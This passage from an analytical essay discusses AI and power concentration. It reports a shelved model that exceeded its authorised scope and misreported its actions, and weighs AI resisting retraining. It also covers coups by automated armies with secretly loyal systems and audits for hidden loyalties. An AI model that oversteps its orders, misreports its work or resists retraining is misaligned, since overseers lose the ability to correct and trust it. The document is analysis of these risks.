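CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More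 Deceptive Than Predecessor*). A ruler would need an AI workforce to do both, because an AI that exceeds its orders and misreports the result is hard to correct.

None of these cases shows an AI workforce trying to take power from its developer. They look more like the work of overzealous employees. But even a small failure rate matters in a large workforce. If 20 million AI workers each committed one serious breach per million workdays, there would be 20 breaches a day. A government could probably handle that many if they were unrelated. It would have much more trouble with something closer to a mutiny, in which one event triggered the same flaw in every copy.

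OpenAI's decision also shows that a developer can sometimes find a problem in time. OpenAI had an older model to keep selling, and people on its staff who could raise concerns. A developer that had replaced those people would have to rely on AI to test AI. A developer in a close race might also release a model it would otherwise have held back.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they control officials and opponents through fear and cannot frighten an AI into confessing or complying. It also predicts that AI will become impossible to align and that automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. However, retraining may work on an AI where punishment does not, and the incidents of 2026 do not show that alignment is impossible. Angry citizens are also less dangerous to a government that no longer needs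 their work, though they could still help a rival or a disloyal insider.

### Obedience and refusal

If developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, they will reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but they will also remove what may be the most serious threat to a dominant developer's control. AI that refused illegitimate orders, such as an order to cancel an election, would limit what the developer could do with its power.

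To prevent a coup, some of the AI in an automated army would have to defend the legitimate government rather than stand aside when unsure. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. A small group can therefore succeed by seizing a radio station, announcing that it has won and relying on everyone else to believe it. Davidson applies this to an automated army in which 10 per cent of the systems secretly obey the plotters. If the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the coup would succeed because nobody would stop it.

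A regime already in power could also retrain its AI to stop refusing. The AI could prevent this only by resisting retraining, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. A possible compromise is to have the AI accept changes only when several independent bodies approve them, much as many countries require more than a simple majority to amend their constitutions. This would work only while those bodies remained independent.

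Checking AI for hidden loyalties involves a similar trade-off. Hadshar points out that audits could stop a company from secretly programming its AI to help it seize power. But a well-intentioned company might hide a way to disable its AI in case a government used it to seize power, and the same audits would find that. Government oversight of AI companies could make a company coup less likely while making it easier for officials to abuse their position.
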